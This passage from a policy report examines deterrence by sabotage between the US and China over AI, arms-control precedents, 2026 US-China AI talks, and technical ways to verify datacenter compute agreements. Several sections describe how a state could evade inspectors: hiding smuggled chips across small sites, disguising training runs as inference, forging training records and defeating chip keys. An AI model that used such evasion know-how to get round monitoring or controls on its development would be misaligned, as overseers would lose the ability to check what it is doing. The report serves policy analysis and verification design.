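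In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. At an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost at least $250 billion. Its owners seem unlikely to agree to leave that much property exposed for the sake of deterrence between the United States and China.

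Soliman also recommends spreading out and hardening the Gulf's datacenters, and he thinks air defence can protect them. Up to 6 May, only 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran had launched in the war got through, so defenders stopped about 95%. Even at that rate, an attacker can keep firing at a datacenter, which can't move. If each drone had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a salvo of 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one hit, and a salvo of 60 would have a 95% chance.

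The Emirates want protection from Iran, but China might see a buried complex full of American chips as an American attempt to put a project out of China's reach. A no-fortification understanding would need to deal with such cases. It could perhaps allow jamming and light concrete, which help against small drones, and forbid deep burial, which would also help against a great power's missiles. Interceptors would be harder to classify because the best of them may work against both drones and missiles.

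### The dispute over staying vulnerable

For people who favour MAIM, Delaney extends the no-fortification idea of Hendrycks and colleagues from buildings to software. He suggests not pursuing cybersecurity level 5, a standard meant to keep out even the most capable state hackers. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and disable them less violently than with a missile. For those who would rather the United States race ahead, he lists opposite measures, including hardened datacenters, training spread over many sites, and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

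Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It combines mutual promises not to attack with better intelligence, continued investment so that the United States does not fall far behind, and resilience across society. Resilience is the centrepiece, and it includes making a first strike on American AI infrastructure impossible. He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. He wants to preserve the ability to retaliate by many different means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

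Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on Cold War nuclear strategy, in which riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, an approach they present as neither a race nor a slowdown. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the related proposal that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Under such a policy, the United States would punish the covert sabotage that MAIM treats as a warning.

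Each step can alarm the state that it is supposed to calm.

| Step | What the state may intend | What its rival may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Burying or hardening datacenters | To remove the temptation to strike first | Soon nobody will be able to stop a bid for dominance. |
| Spreading compute over many sites | To keep working after an attack | Some of the sites are secret. |
| Leaving datacenters exposed while asking the rival to do the same | To show that it is not making a bid | It is preparing to attack. |
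| Promising not to attack | To slow the race | The promise is cover for a project it is hiding. |
| Promising to punish sabotage | To protect its industry | It wants to race without interference. |

The two camps disagree mainly about how suddenly superintelligence would change the balance of power. If using AI to develop better AI could give one country lasting dominance within months, its rival needs a way to stop that process, and hardening the datacenter removes it. If power shifts gradually, as Mazarr expects, being able to destroy a rival's datacenters prevents little and gives both countries a reason to strike early in a crisis. A government unsure which view is right will find it hard to choose between them, and its rival may choose differently.

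A practical advantage of Mazarr's approach is that a state can do most of it without anyone's consent. But hardening takes time, and a rival can watch the work. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates that the first 16 buildings there took a year and ten months to go from early construction to operation. An underground site would probably take longer. Throughout that time, a rival could decide to strike before the work was finished, and a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep. If destroying existing datacenters would delay a determined country only slightly, as the strike model suggests, hardening them matters less than either camp supposes, though a frightened government might disagree.

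A no-fortification understanding would avoid this period of danger, but Beijing would give up more protection than Washington by leaving its sites exposed, because China is less able to strike far from home. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as limits on American cyber defences, which Washington would be very reluctant to grant.

For now, commercial pressure keeps much of the industry concentrated. The five largest AI datacenters account for about 28% of the power capacity across the 99 sites Epoch AI covers. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, partly because larger sites help companies train more capable models. So companies are building large, visible targets without any agreement requiring it. This could change quickly if a strike on an AI datacenter persuaded other governments to do what the Emirates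 are considering.

### Keeping thieves out while staying open to a rival

Defences against missiles are largely separate from defences against intruders. Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to stop intruders, but none of these could stop a drone. A state could therefore promise not to bury its datacenters and still protect them well against criminals and terrorists.

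Software does not allow such a clean division. A flaw that lets Chinese intelligence watch an American project may also let a criminal gang copy the finished model. This puts two parts of the strategy behind MAIM in conflict, because it also aims to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Stopping short of level 5 is meant to ease the conflict, since slightly weaker defences would still defeat most criminals while leaving an opening for a superpower. But as AI improves, a small group may be able to carry out attacks that once needed a state agency.

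A state could instead guard its models and code as tightly as possible while giving only ordinary protection to the systems that control power and cooling. A rival could then shut a project down but would find it much harder to steal the result. Extortionists could also try to shut it down, but they would not get a dangerous model. This would preserve the threat of sabotage but lose the visibility that Delaney hopes weaker security would provide, because a rival that could no longer read the code would need the developer's permission to find out what the machines were doing.

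## What rival states have agreed to, from the Cold War to 2026

Governments that expected to fight each other have occasionally agreed to stay vulnerable to attack, to open their bases to inspection, or not to attack each other's most dangerous sites. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that distrust alone can't explain why such agreements are rare, because a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who come to check one thing also learn about others.

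### When monitoring gives too much away

A deal has to give each side a good chance of noticing if the other cheats, without revealing so much that the monitored side becomes easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. When it is severe, inspections thorough enough to reassure one state endanger the other, so the states reach no deal even though both would be better off with one.

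Their mathematical model compares what a state expects to gain by arming in secret with what it would lose if the deal collapsed. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a secret project costs a state 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance that year of a success worth 60 units, so a year of cheating brings an average net gain of 5 units. Staying in the deal is worth 10 units, which the state loses if the other side notices the project, or if the project succeeds and becomes obvious.

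| How the other side monitors | Chance that a cheat forfeits the deal | Expected loss from cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who notice 30% of projects | 37% | 3.7 | Cheat |
| Inspectors who notice 60% | 64% | 6.4 | Comply |
| The same inspectors, who also learn how to attack | 64% | 2.6 | Cheat |
| Inspectors who notice everything and learn how to attack | 100% | 4 | Cheat |

In the last two rows, the inspecting state could gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. It stays in the deal only if it keeps more of the benefits, which leaves the inspected state with 4 units instead of 10. Even perfect detection then does not deter cheating. The model also leaves out false alarms from monitoring, so it is probably too optimistic for AI.

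MAIM makes the trade-off worse, because the state demanding inspections has also signaled that it may sabotage the site. An inspector who learns where the chillers are and which people can access the control software knows much of what a saboteur needs. A no-fortification understanding would help a little, since a state that has agreed to leave its datacenters vulnerable loses less when a rival learns how vulnerable they are, but it would not stop the rival from copying the models inside.

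Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how a state without banned weapons can look as if it is hiding them. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Iraq obstructed the visits that endangered him most, and senior American officials took this as evidence of banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security. Recordings of his meetings support their account of why he obstructed inspectors, but can't establish that the war would otherwise have been avoided.

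Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a shipyard took years to build one in plain view. They could not do the same for aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so nobody could tell where the civilian industry ended, and American officials ruled out limits for that reason. Inspectors could have told the difference, as Allied supervisors had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop believing British promises of protection if it saw "the bareness of the cupboard".

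Satellites can show the size of a datacenter under construction, much as a battleship can be seen and measured while it is being built. Once the datacenter is running, they cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model, just as the outside of an aircraft factory does not reveal whether it makes civilian or military planes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma such technology creates for states that want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

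During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Some scholars instead blame domestic politics for the scarcity of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal mainly because their rival won't accept enough monitoring to satisfy them. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both would apply in Washington today.

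### Precedents for MAIM's measures

Five agreements come close enough to the proposed measures to be worth comparing.

| Agreement | Main terms | Checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Two sites for missile interceptors on each side, later one | Satellites and other national means | 1972–2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, including permanent monitors at one factory on each side | 1988–2019 |
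| Open Skies Treaty | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The flights are the check | Since 2002, without the United States from 2020 and Russia from 2021 |
| New START | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year on each side, data exchanges | 2011–2026 |
| India-Pakistan agreement of 1988 | No attacks on each other's nuclear facilities | None; the two exchange lists of sites every January | Since 1991 |

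The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for a no-fortification understanding. Washington and Moscow left nearly all of their territory open to nuclear attack, and neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding what they were meant to detect. In 1983 American intelligence noticed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation. Tunnelling into a mountain to house a datacenter would be similarly hard to hide, so a rival could probably use satellites to check a ban on burying datacenters deep underground.

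That makes a ban on burying datacenters one of the more technically achievable measures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that negotiators will focus on capabilities that threaten nuclear deterrents and that states can monitor well enough to restrain. Buried datacenters might qualify if superintelligence is as dangerous as MAIM's proponents believe. The same compute scattered among many ordinary buildings would be much harder to detect.

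The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 so that it could build defences against states outside the treaty, such as North Korea. Drones from a smaller enemy could give either superpower a similar reason to harden its datacenters, as Iranian drones have done for the Emirates. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as stability when it negotiated the treaty. Chinese officials would be right to ask whether an American offer to leave datacenters exposed was also meant to gain an advantage, since American forces are better able to strike far from home.

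Hendrycks and colleagues used the Open Skies Treaty as their example of transparency. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the treaty did not take effect until 2002. A member could fly over any part of another's territory at 72 hours' notice, with the host's officials on board and cameras no sharper than the treaty allowed. Members flew more than 1,500 missions before the United States left. The United States complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. It also accused Russia of using the pictures to choose targets among American and European infrastructure, a complaint that illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security.

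Flights over datacenters, like those under the Open Skies Treaty, would add little to what commercial satellites show. The treaty was more useful to members without their own satellites, and it got military crews used to working with foreign visitors. China never joined, so it lacks that experience.

The history of the INF Treaty is more encouraging for inspections. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Soviet officials suspected espionage, and American policymakers eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans narrowed the request to one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman,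 Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Both governments signed the treaty knowing this arrangement could miss some violations.

An AI inspector that reported only a short verdict would do the same job as that sensor. The comparison is weaker on what has to be measured, because a banned missile had a known size and shape, whereas nobody has yet agreed which features distinguish an intelligence recursion from heavy but ordinary use of AI in research.

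The INF Treaty ended over cheating in 2019, when the United States withdrew, long after the treaty's inspections had expired. Washington had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Critics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) say the United States is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and the five years between accusation and withdrawal are consistent with that. Such a slow response would be useless against a recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect to take months to years.

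New START let American and Russian inspectors choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, while covers hid the warheads' design. The two sides stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and, as relations collapsed, had not resumed them when the treaty expired in February 2026. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russia's military sites. He had other reasons for the suspension, but a state that plans maiming attacks on a rival's datacenters should expect the rival to make the same complaint about inspections there.

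Counting is also less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Once inspectors knew how many warheads a missile carried, they knew most of what mattered about it. From the number of chips in a datacenter, they could work out an upper limit on what it can do, but not what it is doing.

The agreement between India and Pakistan is the simplest of the five and has survived the worst relations. Each country promises not to attack the other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else do so, and every 1 January each sends the other a list of its facilities and their coordinates. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. In January 2026 they exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year, eight months after they fought for four days with missiles and drones. The agreement has probably lasted because it requires little of either country and binds both equally, and because both would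 suffer if a strike released radiation. It supports the conclusion in War on the Rocks that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are good.

A promise of this kind is closer to Mazarr's proposal than to MAIM, since it rules out the attacks that MAIM depends on. The site lists are still relevant to transparency about AI projects. Washington and Beijing could list datacenters that serve hospitals, banks and ordinary customers and agree to spare them even in a crisis. Unlike the South Asian sites, which deserve protection whatever work goes on there, a datacenter would deserve it only while no one was using it for a recursion. The list would therefore be worth little unless each side could check how the other's datacenters were being used.

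### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have never inspected each other's nuclear forces, and their officials first met to discuss AI only in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, and the pledge covered how armies use AI rather than how companies develop it. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan in October 2025 but to no measures on AI.

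Contacts between the United States and China increased in 2026. After a summit in Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* also reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent's aim supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that great powers can cooperate most easily against terrorists and criminals.

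Officials talked again in July and argued about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The dispute matters for inspections because an American laboratory that suspects Chinese rivals of copying its products will not want Chinese visitors.

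Two weeks later the talks resumed alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, though the Geneva talks came earlier.

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September produced the most definite result so far. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to exchange views regularly on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports the same two items from the White House fact sheet, so this time the two governments' accounts match. The Americans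 call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it respects the American wording.

In a November speech, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither step gives anyone access to a datacenter, but shared testing methods could still help in setting a red line.

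The channel could help keep incidents from escalating. If an American company's AI agents strayed into a Chinese network, Washington could explain before Beijing mistook the intrusion for sabotage. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to share. Covert sabotage would also weaken trust in the channel, because a government that had just corrupted a rival's training run would have to lie or stay silent, and the rival would then have less reason to believe its next honest warning.

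Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. In China, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations.

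The two presidents may have said more in private than Beijing published, but this is still a poor start toward common knowledge of red lines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

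Trump's statements that week are difficult to reconcile. On the day of the summit, Euronews reported his opposition to global rules in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The following day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when talks on them would start. Perhaps he objects to global rules but not to bilateral ones. The only text that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to together in Shenzhen, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

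By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other. They had announced no limits on AI development, no inspections and no understanding about fortification or sabotage. Their presidents expected to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

The strongest pressure for further agreement has come from people who build AI. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. But Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed talk of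 AI taking over the world and said America could not let China take the lead.

Amodei proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). American law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves.

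The waiting period comes at the most important point for MAIM, when a new model is about to speed up research on its successor. If both countries observed it, each would have two or three months to look for signs of a recursion before the next step, and a frightened government would have less reason to attack immediately. Evaluators who already worked inside American laboratories could also show foreign negotiators what an inspector would need to see.

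If only the leading country waited between generations of models, it would lose ground. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies are eight months ahead, that each generation takes four months in both countries, and that only the Americans wait 75 days between generations. After three waits their lead is down to about two weeks, and the fourth puts them behind. The real loss would be smaller, because the companies could do other work while waiting, and the wait might also slow a rival that learns from their products. Still, a government that fears losing would want proof that the other side was waiting too. Amodei's evaluators could provide that proof about American companies only to someone who trusted them, and Beijing has no obvious reason to trust them.

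### What each side would have to give up

Trump still describes AI as a race. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead. Bessent's remarks support that reading. He said that agreeing to keep humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way can easily accept a hotline but is very unlikely to accept a limit on its best laboratories.

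Beijing talks about safety more readily than Trump does. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the September summit, China proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But both leaders have resisted calls to slow the technology, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. Before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes him as adding that China's position was the same.

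China would gain more than the United States from limits on the leading country in AI, but openness may also hurt it more. Inspectors could find out whether Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, as Bessent believes, and how much Chinese laboratories depend on smuggled hardware. They could also show Washington which of its export controls were working. Chinese commentators already resist nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow on similar grounds. Global Times calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

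The United States and China disagree most openly about chips. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, called the best ones "crown jewels" and said they were not part of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in datacenters abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

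Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks. That separation has worked for a dialogue and a hotline, but it would not work for inspections. Inspectors would have to start by counting chips, including smuggled ones, and every new American export control gives China more reason to hide the smuggled chips.

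The current contacts also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as they were both in charge. Vaynman argues in a recent book that uncertainty about future leaders can make agreements more likely. States that have relied on informal understandings may turn them into lightly monitored agreements as a hedge against the next leader, and states that expect deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. On this theory, the approaching 2028 election could give Beijing a reason to get Trump's promises in writing. Those promises would more likely cover the hotline and human control of weapons than inspections.

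Private companies complicate any promise Washington makes. An American president can't simply order a laboratory to share its research plans with Chinese inspectors, as a Soviet leader could order a missile factory to admit Americans. The government has some influence over these companies, though. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build datacenters abroad, and in September several of the largest developers signed an accord with his administration on overseeing their own models.

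On 3 December officials met six of the signatories to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board will then aim to review compliance. The external audits give outsiders a regular role in checking frontier models, which an international arrangement could build on. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, so a Chinese government that suspected a secret recursion would have little reason to trust the auditors' findings.

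## Technical studies of datacenter inspections

If the Chinese government distrusted auditors chosen by American companies, it would want its own inspectors, or at least a say in choosing them. Those inspectors would need methods that work even when their host is trying to deceive them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into four questions: whether a datacenter is doing the work its owner declared, whether that work follows the agreed rules, whether the datacenter is also doing undeclared work, and whether the country has large stocks of undeclared chips. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because checking smaller amounts would intrude on far more people.

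A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would catch 90% of violations at known datacenters but only 30% of secret datacenters. The state would then build a secret one, and watching the known sites more closely would not raise the 30% chance of catching it. The earlier example of inspectors who catch 95% of dangerous projects therefore assumes they are good at all four tasks.

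### Counting chips and keeping them in place

Inspectors can most easily start counting AI chips at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the plant and track it from owner to owner until it is destroyed. This chain of custody would reveal chips that leave for a datacenter but never arrive. It would require access to the plants and to the sales records of everyone who handles the chips afterwards.

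Its main weakness is that the records don't cover chips sold before they began. There are millions of these chips, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of them. They include the chips already smuggled into China, which a government could leave out of its declaration without falsifying any new records.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret datacenters. The world has tens of thousands of datacenters, and probably only a small fraction of them contain AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a state may not need a single large building that spies could find.

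On a site visit, inspectors would compare the chips in the racks with the register, but they would only need to check a random sample. Suppose a datacenter has declared 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 150 of the declared chips, picked at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 200, the chance drops to 26%, but 200 chips are also much less dangerous. The owner could bring the missing chips back before an announced visit or show the inspectors counterfeits, so visits have to come at short notice and inspectors need a way to test that a chip is genuine.

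Between visits, cameras would watch the racks and doors, and tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened a server. Datacenters already have cameras, so the harder step is to give foreign inspectors the footage or, more likely, let them install their own cameras. Joint guards could also check what goes in and out of the gates, as Americans and Soviets did at each other's missile factories. A host could still tamper with the cameras or fake the seals, so inspectors would keep returning to examine them. Even if all these measures worked, inspectors would learn only that the chips had not been moved.

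Engineers could also locate chips from a distance. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the farthest the chip could be from each server. This spares the host a visit and reveals only roughly where the chip is. But the chip is identified by a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys on existing chips would be safe from a capable state.

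### Working out what the chips are doing

Power meters are among the least intrusive ways to check a datacenter's work, because they don't read any code. Baker and colleagues describe three signs that the owner may be running something besides the declared work: the work seems to take longer than it should, the chips use more electricity than it needs, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match it.

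These measurements have a margin of error that a cheater can exploit. If meters can account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which is large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition. Ten such sites could hide the equivalent of 50,000 chips. A developer can also disguise the forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of slowing a training run by 20% so that it looks like a model answering customers. A determined government would readily accept that delay.

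Inspectors could reduce this problem by reading a program's code once, recording how much power the chips use while running it, and afterwards watching only for departures from that pattern. The host would need to show its code again only when the program changed much.

Network taps give inspectors more information. A tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and they put a foreign-approved device inside machines that a rival has threatened to sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple device with a published design, scan every copy for anything added, and take some apart at random. A government might accept this after years of practice, but probably not during a dispute about maiming attacks.

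Another approach, proposed by Scher and Thiergart, is to make forbidden work impractical by arranging chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which the slow connections would prevent, but each group could still answer text queries. Inspectors could check the arrangement by looking at the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. The limits on outside connections might have to be so tight that they would also rule out services that handle images or video.

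This is one of the more practical ideas for enforcing a limit on training, but it is poorly suited to enforcing MAIM's red line. The AI agents in an intelligence recursion do their research by running already trained models, which slow connections are meant to allow. Slow connections would hinder the agents when they tried to train a large successor, and perhaps during bigger experiments, but by then the automated research would already be well under way. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover the running of models and their later training as well as the initial training run.

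Checks on declared training runs expose more of a developer's confidential information. The developer keeps detailed records of a run, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on other computers to see whether the results approximately match. If 5% of the pieces are false, repeating 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, so checking a run takes a modest amount of computation. But a developer might fabricate records that pass this test for work it never did. Researchers have devised further tests to detect such forgeries, though Baker and colleagues list the development of better ones as an unsolved problem.

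The repeated pieces have to run somewhere both sides trust. Baker and colleagues imagine a room within a room, where the inspectors supply and guard the computers inside so the host cannot alter the result. The host guards the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people on their way out, so that only a short answer leaves. This could work for two countries willing to staff it together. But the developer still has to hand over its code and finished model, which Scher and Thiergart think could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons.

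Manufacturers could also build the checks into AI chips. Each chip would sign a record of every job it ran, giving inspectors a more complete view than any other method. It could also block forbidden jobs, which would help with enforcement but alarm a country that bought its chips from a rival. The obstacle is security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and establishing trust inside a chip. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

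### Undeclared sites and the people who know about them

Satellites can spot large construction projects and new power lines without anyone's permission. But Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI datacenter from an ordinary one, and may not always distinguish a datacenter from a factory, though the cooling equipment may help. A search might succeed if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

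A state could stay below that size by spreading its chips out. Epoch AI estimates that China holds smuggled compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which would fill 13 sites of 50,000 chips or 132 sites of 5,000. Satellites have a fair chance of finding some of the 13 but could easily miss most of the 132, especially if they were in old warehouses. But running one project across so many sites would be slow and awkward, and each site would need staff, electricity and deliveries that could reveal it.

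People can reveal violations that satellites miss. A secret project would need some of the hundreds or thousands of experts who can build advanced AI or its chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking where these experts work. Inspectors could interview them separately and look for contradictions. A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe and private way to report a violation. Baker and colleagues note that such programmes could help with all four questions without any new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people know the secret, and on how loyal they are or how well they lie.

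A state can therefore protect its secret by telling fewer people and punishing those who talk. An engineer who exposed a secret project would risk prison in either country, and probably worse in China. Automation makes secrecy easier because a fully autonomous recursion could run with a handful of people, while an ordinary research programme involves hundreds who might have doubts about it. So interviews and whistleblowers would be least useful for the project that MAIM most needs to detect.

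### Readiness and early tests

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement alone. They think the last three could offer some assurance with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues remain fairly optimistic because they found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. Those answers still have to be turned into devices that both Chinese and American engineers have tried to break.

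Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about the technology and expect most methods to need years of development. But they are more optimistic that governments could verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors in, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The table gives their rough estimates of how long some of the methods would take to develop.

| Method | Time needed |
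|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners; counting chips on site; satellite images; tracking key experts | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a datacenter | Under two years |
| Locating chips by timing their replies | Two to four years |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with each existing chip | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and install |
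| Full security inside new AI chips | Perhaps three to five years |

The methods that help to show what chips are doing would take longer to put in place than those that only count them. If a maiming attack delayed superintelligence by one to three years, as the strike model suggests for a late attack, two governments could use the time to set up registers and visits. They probably would not finish the sealed processors in that time, even if they agreed on a design immediately. The estimates also assume substantial political will, which is hard to find before a crisis.

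Some of the components have had early trials. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using a chip feature called Confidential Computing. The feature lets two parties run one agreed calculation on their combined secrets without revealing them to each other, so an evaluator can test a model without seeing inside it or showing the developer the test. Developers have also published the code for a limited version of the signed job records. These demonstrations are useful, but the pilot had Anthropic's cooperation, and a government hiding a recursion would try to defeat the inspection.

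### A purpose-built inspectorate

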